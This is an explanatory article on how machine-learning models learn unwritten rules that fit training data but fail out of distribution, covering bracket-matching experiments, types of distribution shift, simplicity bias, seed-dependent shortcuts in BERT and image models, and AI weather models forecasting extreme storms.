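# Out-of-distribution failure of models that rely on latent rules, and whether those rules can be interpreted

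## What are latent rules and out-of-distribution inputs?

A latent rule is a regularity that a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on but that nobody wrote into the model. Developers supply examples and a method for fitting the model to them. The fitted model then behaves as though it followed a rule, and people have to work out afterwards what that rule is. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a source, or appears in proportions, that the training examples did not cover. A latent rule can give the right answer on every familiar input and the wrong answer on out-of-distribution ones, and someone who sees only familiar inputs cannot tell that this will happen.

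### Written rules and fitted weights

Some programs have rules that anyone can look up. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, was an expert system, which is a program that reasons from if-then rules written by people. Under its RULE036, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, MYCIN concludes that it is bacteroides, with a strength of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Medical experts stated such rules in English, and a programmer turned each one into code. The collection grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. A doctor could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, and the program would print the number of the rule that might have established it and the clause that had failed. If the advice was bad, someone could find the rule at fault and change it.

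Systems of this kind proved brittle and hard to extend to complex, noisy problems, according to *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of attempts to combine written rules with neural networks. Neural networks do far better on raw data such as images and text, but they don't come with a list of rules.

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output for a given input is called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose characteristic component is the attention head. For each position in a sequence, an attention head computes how much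 information to take from each of the other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer with a model that ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

Training a network means running it on an example, comparing its output with the correct label, shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

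A set of weights can amount to a rule. For example, a single unit could read a string of brackets with a weight of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Its sum is zero exactly when the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so the unit can test whether the numbers are equal. But a person who inspected it would find only a row of ones and minus ones. In a network with billions of less regular weights, working out the rule is a research problem.

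### Two rules for brackets

Brackets also provide the simplest case of two rules fitting the same examples. A model reads a string such as `(())` and must answer true or false. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules the model might follow. In these rules, n is the length of the string, o(j) is the number of opening brackets among its first j symbols, and c(j) is the number of closing brackets among them.

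- Equal-count rule: true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested rule: true if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The extra condition means that no closing bracket may arrive before it has an opening bracket to close.

| String | Opening minus closing, after each symbol | Equal-count rule | Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `((` | 1, 2 | false | false |
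| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false |

A nested string always has equal counts, so *Patterning* (2026) sorts strings into three classes, which are nested, equal in count but not nested, and unequal in count. Li and colleagues built their training data from the first and third classes, which both rules label correctly. They kept strings of the second class, such as `())(`, out of training and used them afterwards to test which rule each of 270 trained models followed.

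These disputed strings are common. Of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten opening and ten closing brackets, only 16,796, or one in eleven, are properly nested, and the two rules give different answers on all the rest. To keep the data ambiguous between the two rules, an experimenter therefore has to deliberately exclude a very large class of strings. Gaps in real data, by contrast, usually arise by accident, and nobody has a list of them.

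### Three things that people call "the rule"

Talk about "the rule" a model has learned tends to run together three different things.

One is the intended rule, which is the rule the designers wanted the model to learn or the rule that generated the training labels. In the bracket data, the labels fit both candidate rules equally well. Nesting counts as the intended rule only because Li and colleagues chose to score their models by it. Outside the laboratory, people often can't write down the intended rule, which is frequently why they train a model.

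The learned rule is the rule that best describes what the trained model does, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. It is a description of behaviour. If a model answers true to `())(` and to other strings of that class, its learned rule is equal-count, whatever its makers had in mind. (Whether following a rule is anything more than fitting a description is an old question in philosophy.)

The model also carries out a procedure internally. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as an algorithm, implemented by the weights, that transforms the activations step by step until an output appears. Several procedures can implement the same rule. To check nesting, a program can keep a running total of opening minus closing brackets and reject the string if the total ever drops below zero or ends above it. It can also keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing the top one whenever a matching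 closing bracket arrives. With a single type of bracket, the two methods always agree. The task in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has three types, and running totals are not enough to check them. In `([)]`, the total for each type never drops below zero and ends at zero, but the brackets cross.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes another procedure that suits a transformer. The procedure marks every adjacent matching pair, sets those brackets aside, marks the pairs that are now adjacent, and accepts the string if nothing is left. These two rounds are enough for strings nested at most two deep, the only strings the construction is meant to handle. Given `((()))`, the procedure would have one pair left after the second round and would reject the string, even though it is properly nested. Tests on shallow strings alone would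 show no difference between this procedure and the running total.

Li and colleagues explain the distinction using terms from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the parts that implement the algorithm. In Marr's terms, the learned rule is what the system computes, and the procedure is the algorithm.

A shortcut is a learned rule that differs from the intended one but gives the right answers on familiar data, for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the healthy samples from the diseased ones almost perfectly using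 age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but those differences would mostly vanish among real patients. A heuristic is a looser notion, a rule of thumb that is right on a limited range of inputs. For example, the rule "reject any string that begins with a closing bracket" never rejects a correctly nested string, but it accepts many bad ones.

Shortcuts get into data even when researchers watch for them. The brackets task in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* includes faulty strings made by deleting one bracket. A model could identify these by their length, without checking the nesting (the paper reports evidence that its models did not). *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses no faulty examples, on the grounds that a set that rules out shortcuts is difficult to design. Its models see only correct strings and predict,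 after each bracket, which symbols may come next. This task distinguishes the two rules. After `()`, the nested rule forbids a closing bracket, but the equal-count rule permits one because a later opening bracket could restore the balance.

### Training distribution and distribution in use

Statisticians describe a source of data by its joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting the input x together with the label y. Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q the distribution that the model meets in use. Data are in-distribution if they come from P, and out-of-distribution if they come from a Q that differs from it. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

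P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the label. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between P and Q.

In covariate shift, the input distribution Q(x) differs from P(x), but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian.

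In label shift, the reverse case, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may become rarer but still cause the same symptoms. The effect on a model can be large. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick people and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If one person in ten is sick, half of those who test positive have the disease. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, only about 8% do, although the test and the symptoms haven't changed.

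Concept shift means the right label for the same input changes, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). The textbook chapter's example is soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so a translation system might need to produce different words in different places.

Real changes seldom fit just one of these patterns. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include degraded camera mountings, heavier rain than the designers planned for, events too dangerous to collect data on, and a car designed for American roads being used in Britain. Moving the car to Britain probably changes several factors at once. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that covariate shift and label shift are popular partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics have found neither assumption sufficient on its own for common tasks. The terms also vary. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution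 Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of a class that was absent from training, while Hodge and colleagues call this "label shift".

The disputed bracket strings do not fit any of the three definitions well. The string `())(` has probability zero under the training distribution, so P(y | x), which is P(x, y) divided by P(x), becomes zero divided by zero, and there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the two distributions cover different inputs, as they do here. Whether `())(` should count as true depends on which rule people meant, and the training data do not settle that.

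### What a test score covers

Developers normally test a finished model on part of their data that they kept out of training. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, its accuracy under P is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn from P. The model's answers to inputs that have probability zero under P don't affect this accuracy. A bracket model that follows the equal-count rule therefore scores 100% on held-out data from P, but 0% on a Q made up entirely of disputed strings when nesting determines the correct answer. A larger test set from P would not reveal the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under P.

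A model can fail even when the inputs do not change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures look the same as before, so no method that uses only the pictures could detect the change. The paper concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how P and Q are related. Many models still work under Q, but the test score does not guarantee that they will.

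Assumptions that link P and Q can restore a guarantee. Under covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x). If night images make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the inputs the model will receive, each one gets a weight of ten. This works only where P(x) is above zero, because otherwise the weight is infinite.

A more general bound uses the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of cases. Accuracy under Q cannot differ from accuracy under P by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.02, 97% accuracy under P means at least 95% under Q. The bracket training data and the disputed strings have no inputs in common, so the distance between them is 1, and the bound allows any accuracy from 0 to 100% on the disputed strings.

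## Why do models with equal test scores behave differently on new inputs?

Suppose a model must answer yes or no from three yes/no inputs, such as whether a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. The inputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. If a doctor labels six of them, the right answer for each of the other two could still be yes or no. A function gives one answer for every combination, so 2² = 4 functions agree with all six labels. The labels give no reason to prefer any of the four.

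When labels are yes or no, the number of functions that fit all of them doubles with each unlabelled case. For example, ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations. If people label 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, still fit every label. A test on held-back labelled cases cannot separate these functions, because they differ only on the 24 unlabelled cases.

### What a learner adds to the data

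*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises David Wolpert's 1996 version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes/no problems. In the doctor example, two of the four functions that fit the six labels give yes for the seventh combination and two give no, so any prediction there matches half of the functions. The same is true of the eighth. A learner that beats chance on some of the four functions must therefore do worse than chance on others.

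The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and in almost all of those problems the labels follow no pattern. Real problems usually have patterns, so a learner can do well if it tends to prefer, among the rules that fit its data, those that suit these patterns. A learner's tendency to prefer some fitting rules over others is called its inductive bias, and every learner that beats chance on unseen cases has one.

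In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the bias toward simple functions in small networks with seven yes/no inputs. They labelled 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, which left 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit the labels. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. Trained networks did much better, provided the function behind the labels was simple.

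To find out why, the researchers gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each one computed. The probability of a function f fell steeply with its complexity K(f), roughly within the bound

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures how poorly the function's list of 128 answers compresses. There are vastly more complex functions than simple ones, since their number grows roughly as 2^K, and the bias was strong enough to cancel that growth. When the researchers drew the starting weights from a much wider range, the bias weakened. The networks still fitted all 64 training cases, but made more errors on the rest when the target was simple. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did poorly.

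A preference for simple functions explains much of why networks work on unseen cases, but it can also lead them to the wrong rule. In the same experiments, the function that the strongly biased networks reached most often was typically simpler than the target. If a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training data and the shortcut is simpler, this bias favours the shortcut.

### How the training data sway the choice

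Changing the training data can change which rule a model learns, even if both rules fit the old and new data perfectly. Li and Webb (2026) show this with a pattern puzzle in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* A small language model reads three tokens (words or other units of text) in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must complete the second group in the same pattern. If the first group is `cat dog cat` and the second starts with `sun map`, the answer is `sun`. If the first group is `cat dog dog` instead, the answer is `map`.

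The intended rule is to compare the third token with the first two. Li and Webb created a shortcut by making some tokens appear only as A during training and others only as B. They call the share of the vocabulary reserved in this way the role-token bias. At 100%, the third token alone reveals the pattern, so a model can succeed by memorising each token's role instead of comparing tokens. For the final test, they swapped the two reserved groups, so that the memorised roles pointed to the wrong pattern.

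Accuracy on familiar data was near its maximum at every level of bias. On the swapped test, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens got worse as the bias rose and failed at 100%. Models with a much larger vocabulary did well at every level, even at 100%, where the shortcut fitted their training data perfectly. Li and Webb expected this because they thought greater diversity would make shortcuts less workable. The roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorise and those of thousands are harder, but comparing tokens takes the same procedure whatever the vocabulary size.

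They also tested whether the models represented the pattern internally. While a model was running, they replaced the average activations for ABA examples with the average for ABB examples, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern requires. This "flip rate" fell from 98% with no reserved tokens to near 0% when all tokens were reserved. In a separate experiment without reserved tokens, it was 0% with a vocabulary of 50, 5% with 100 and close to 100% from 500 upwards. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate with a vocabulary of 100 from 5% to 95%. These figures were measured when each model first became accurate, and with much longer training the flip rate also rose in the small-vocabulary models. Architecture mattered far less, and even a plain network with no attention heads reached 100% when the vocabulary was large.

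In grammar, the deciding examples can come from a different task altogether. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules are possible:

- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. This is the rule of English.

For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The two rules agree on every question in the training set. In some versions of the experiment, the models also had to copy other statements word for word, which requires neither rule.

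Qin and colleagues trained each version with 50 random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements contained no centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause as "who doesn't sing" does. When all the copied statements contained them, the models strongly favoured the rule. The researchers think this is because predicting the next word in such a sentence means linking a verb to a subject several words back, which a tree-like structure does more efficiently than tracking neighbouring words.

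The number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements had a separate effect. With fewer than five, models handled the structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the disputed questions fluctuated during training and differed from seed to seed. With 50 or more, models settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, greater diversity made models settle on the linear rule instead. So diverse data encouraged a general rule, but not necessarily the intended one. The vocabulary had only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

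### When a preference for simplicity recovers the hidden variables

Under some conditions, a preference for simple functions provably leads to the right internal description of the data. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes that d hidden yes/no variables, z₁ to z_d, each written as 1 or −1, generate everything the model observes through a reversible process. Any function of these variables is then a weighted sum of products such as z₁ or z₁z₃, and its degree is the number of variables in its largest product. For example, z₁ has degree 1, and z₁z₂, which is 1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they don't, has degree 2.

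A model can solve a task directly from its inputs, or first compute an internal representation and work out the answer from that. Zhang and colleagues add up the degrees of all the functions in a solution and assume that the model has a low-degree bias, so that it learns the solution with the lowest total among those that fit perfectly. For a single task, the direct solution's total is never higher than that of a solution with an internal representation. With many tasks, the solution with a representation can have the lower total, because all the tasks share that representation.

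We still need to show which representation the model will compute. Suppose it stores u = z₁z₂ and z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. This loses no information, since z₁ = uz₂. Checking whether z₁ and z₂ agree now has degree 1 instead of 2, but reading off z₁ has degree 2 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for representations. If tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible tasks, their average degree is the same under every representation that keeps all the information.

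The tie breaks when simple tasks are more common. In the main theorem, each task is drawn by first choosing a maximum degree k between 1 and d, with every value possible, and then choosing a random task of degree k or less. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the optimal solution stores the hidden variables themselves, though possibly in a different order and with some signs reversed.

The assumptions are demanding. The model must fit every task perfectly and minimise the total degree exactly, but real training does both only approximately at best. Some tasks must have a single hidden variable as their answer, although these tasks can be extremely rare and the researchers conjecture that they are often unnecessary. Every combination of hidden variables must also have some chance of appearing in training, which is a strong condition because many out-of-distribution failures involve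 combinations that never appeared.

A model that has the hidden variables can cope better with gaps in the data for a later task. Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which only a limited number of the variables equal −1, and test data with no such limit. For certain high-degree tasks, a model that uses the hidden variables makes no errors on the test. The lowest-degree direct solution also fits the training data perfectly, but its mean squared error on the test is above 1, worse than answering 0 every time.

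The architecture also has to suit the tasks, because it affects which functions the network can represent easily. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. Networks of these units build curves out of straight pieces, so they can fit x² or x³ closely within the training range but be badly wrong outside it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units with units that either square the sum or pass it on unchanged, errors outside the range fell considerably.

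### Same data, different seed

Training the same model repeatedly is how researchers usually find that several rules fit the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuned, or further trained, it in 100 separate runs to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same BERT weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

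On the ordinary test, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it takes a shortcut and answers "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs that swap the subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the first sentence was in the passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", every model, whatever its random seed, got at least 96% of the misleading pairs wrong.

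McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many different low-error solutions and that small accidents determine which one a model reaches. A 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models, reported in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives this some support. The models that handled the word-overlap pairs fairly well and those that relied on the shortcut sit in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights, so the two groups look like distinct solutions rather than random variation around one.

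D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem extends well beyond language. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on the training distribution. This differs from cases where a shortcut improves the test score. For example, surgeons' ink marks near suspicious moles can carry information that the skin in the photograph lacks, so any model trained for the best score would use them. In such cases, identically trained models should share the same defect. If they fail in different ways, the data didn't determine which solution training would find.

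Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the data. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 1.2 with a one-day period. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

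D'Amour and colleagues then retrained large networks with different seeds and compared ordinary tests with tests on inputs chosen to reveal differences.

| System | Runs | Ordinary test | Test for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
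| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Same correlation with the share of women: 0.26 to 0.51 |

They found similar effects in medical models designed for real use. Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Among ten versions of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy on one skin type varied somewhat more than chance would explain, although the researchers call that result exploratory. They also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic markers. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance on that group poorly predicted their performance on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135). In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found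 that changing only the data order or only the starting weights could shift out-of-distribution accuracy by over 90 percentage points.

### Do more data or larger models remove the problem?

The counting argument suggests that more data can remove this disagreement only if it is the right kind of data, and experiments support this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape, and left some combinations out of training. Accuracy on the missing combinations improved when the training data covered more combinations and more values of each property, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. They also prove that seeing each value in just two combinations can be enough for a network to recognise the missing ones, if it represents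 each image as a sum of parts, one for each property.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with about two billion parameters to 460 hours of clean recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The resulting models' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the original source had the highest on Common Voice.

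Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. With 460 hours of clean recordings, changing the seed produced more variation than changing the compression on 23 of 30 measures of how unequally the model treats groups of speakers. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced that count to 6. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Variety probably helped more than volume, although the experiment that tried to separate the two was too small to settle it.

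The idea that larger models help has better support. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Making the models wider or deeper raised the share that succeeded. Single-layer models all failed on the longer sums, even with perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, so some minimum capacity was necessary.

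Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They made 80 versions of each model by randomising its top, then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the versions with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly 25% or more. Because the training mix included such questions, this is evidence about how reliably a model acquires a skill more than about how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

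Larger models do not always show less variation between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested an image model that was larger than ResNet-50 and had first been trained on 300 million images. It was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on distorted images. Its runs varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, pairs of runs disagreed about 25% of the images, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter speech model and three seeds, the gap between seeds was 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

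Extra capacity can make a shortcut easier to learn. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb's standard model, which has 86 million parameters, had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the pattern puzzle. A model with about half a million parameters took longer to solve the puzzle, but had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb think the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. The larger model eventually represented the pattern too, after about 6.5 times as much training as it had needed to solve the puzzle.

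Direct evidence is scarce for the largest language models because training one from scratch dozens of times costs too much. Zhao and colleagues therefore randomised only the top of pretrained models. Their method leaves out any variation that arises during pretraining, and D'Amour and colleagues found with BERT that the pretraining seed also affects which shortcuts a model relies on.

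## What do out-of-distribution failures look like, and how common are they now?

Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from testing trained models on changed inputs. A model may rely on an incidental feature of its training images, or underestimate events stronger than any in its training data. It may give the same answer after a change that should reverse it, or skillfully pursue the wrong goal. It may also solve a problem but fail when only the names and numbers change.

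A failure does less harm if something warns the user about it. Many models attach a confidence to each answer, often as a probability. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee it elsewhere.

### Rulers in photographs of skin lesions

Narla and colleagues reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018) that their classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often with cancers in the training images. The learned rule combined signs of disease with a sign that a doctor had been suspicious. A ruler is still a useful clue in new photographs from the same clinics. But the rule would cause false alarms in a clinic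 that measures every lesion, and the absence of a ruler in patients' own photographs could make a real cancer look safer.

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues measured the effect of surgeons' ink marks, the clue mentioned in the previous section. They gave a commercial melanoma classifier images of the same 107 harmless moles with and without the marks. It correctly classified 90 of the moles as harmless without the ink, but only 49 with it. A doctor checking for a warning would have seen a higher melanoma score and no hint that the ink had raised it.

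### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

An AI weather model uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. The rule it is meant to learn is how the atmosphere behaves in storms of any strength. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can learn from weaker cyclones how stronger ones develop.

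Their model, FourCastNet, learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They deleted every moment from the 1979 to 2015 data when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed as much data but kept those cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random weights, then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures all fell below 970 hectopascals.

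The control models forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The models without strong cyclones in their training data forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in that data, these models predicted that it would weaken. The learned rule appears to pull tropical storms back towards the strengths in the training data. The usual scores did not reflect this failure, since both versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

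Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and are more confident when the runs agree. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran each of the five networks trained without strong cyclones from 51 starting conditions, and every forecast had the storm weakening from the beginning. Retraining with new seeds exposed disagreements in the language and image models of the previous section, but it did not reveal the problem here because all five networks' training data lacked strong cyclones.

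The models did transfer some knowledge between oceans. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the Western Pacific only, the models still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on everything. Removing North Atlantic cyclones gave a similar result. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low and they stayed in the training data throughout. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat of condensing water vapour. FourCastNet therefore generalised between regions, but not from weak storms to strong ones or between storms that work differently.

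The same distinction may explain a forecast that looked like extrapolation. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where the highest value in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. The researchers therefore trained GraphCast further on data that capped those storms' rain at 30 millimetres but left the Dubai records unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, while its forecast of the winds and pressure stayed accurate.

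This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to others, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate, because capping replaces strong examples with false weak ones. Even a model that could extrapolate would learn from these that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by deleting the data.

### Do newer weather models still fail on records?

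A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind more than the leading physics-based model did, and that their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. Several groups have since argued that the comparison was unfair. The AI models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 75% chance of reaching 38°C and a 25% chance of reaching 42°C. The average is 39°C, which is below the record. If we check only the days that reached 42°C, the forecast will be three degrees too low every time, even if it predicted the average perfectly.

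*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model before comparing them. After recalibration, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. A more direct solution is to test models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for heat over land in 2022, comparing two AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

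| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with a standard statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics model, and their probabilities were close to calibrated even for records. Statistically correcting the physics model reduced its misses just as much, but made it predict too many records.

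In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) moved the threshold further and further past each local record, in steps scaled to how much local extremes vary from year to year. Four AI ensembles beat the ECMWF ensemble for heat and cold at almost every step, and for heat their lead grew as the threshold moved further past the record. For wind, their lead shrank as records became more extreme and forecasts reached further ahead. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, switching the reference data from one reconstruction of the weather to another could reverse the ranking of the models.

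These results contradict the general claim that AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather, but they are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, and the AI ensembles were trained on decades of global weather. Neither study removed comparable heatwaves from the training data, so the models may have learned from similar heat elsewhere, as GraphCast did for rain in Dubai.

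A cyclone's strength remains harder to forecast than its position. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on storms from 2025. FGN, the AI model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the spread of its forecasts was not fully calibrated. Training on more suitable data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, and reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models do. The US National Hurricane Center has received the model's forecasts since June 2025.

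### Drug molecules in altered proteins

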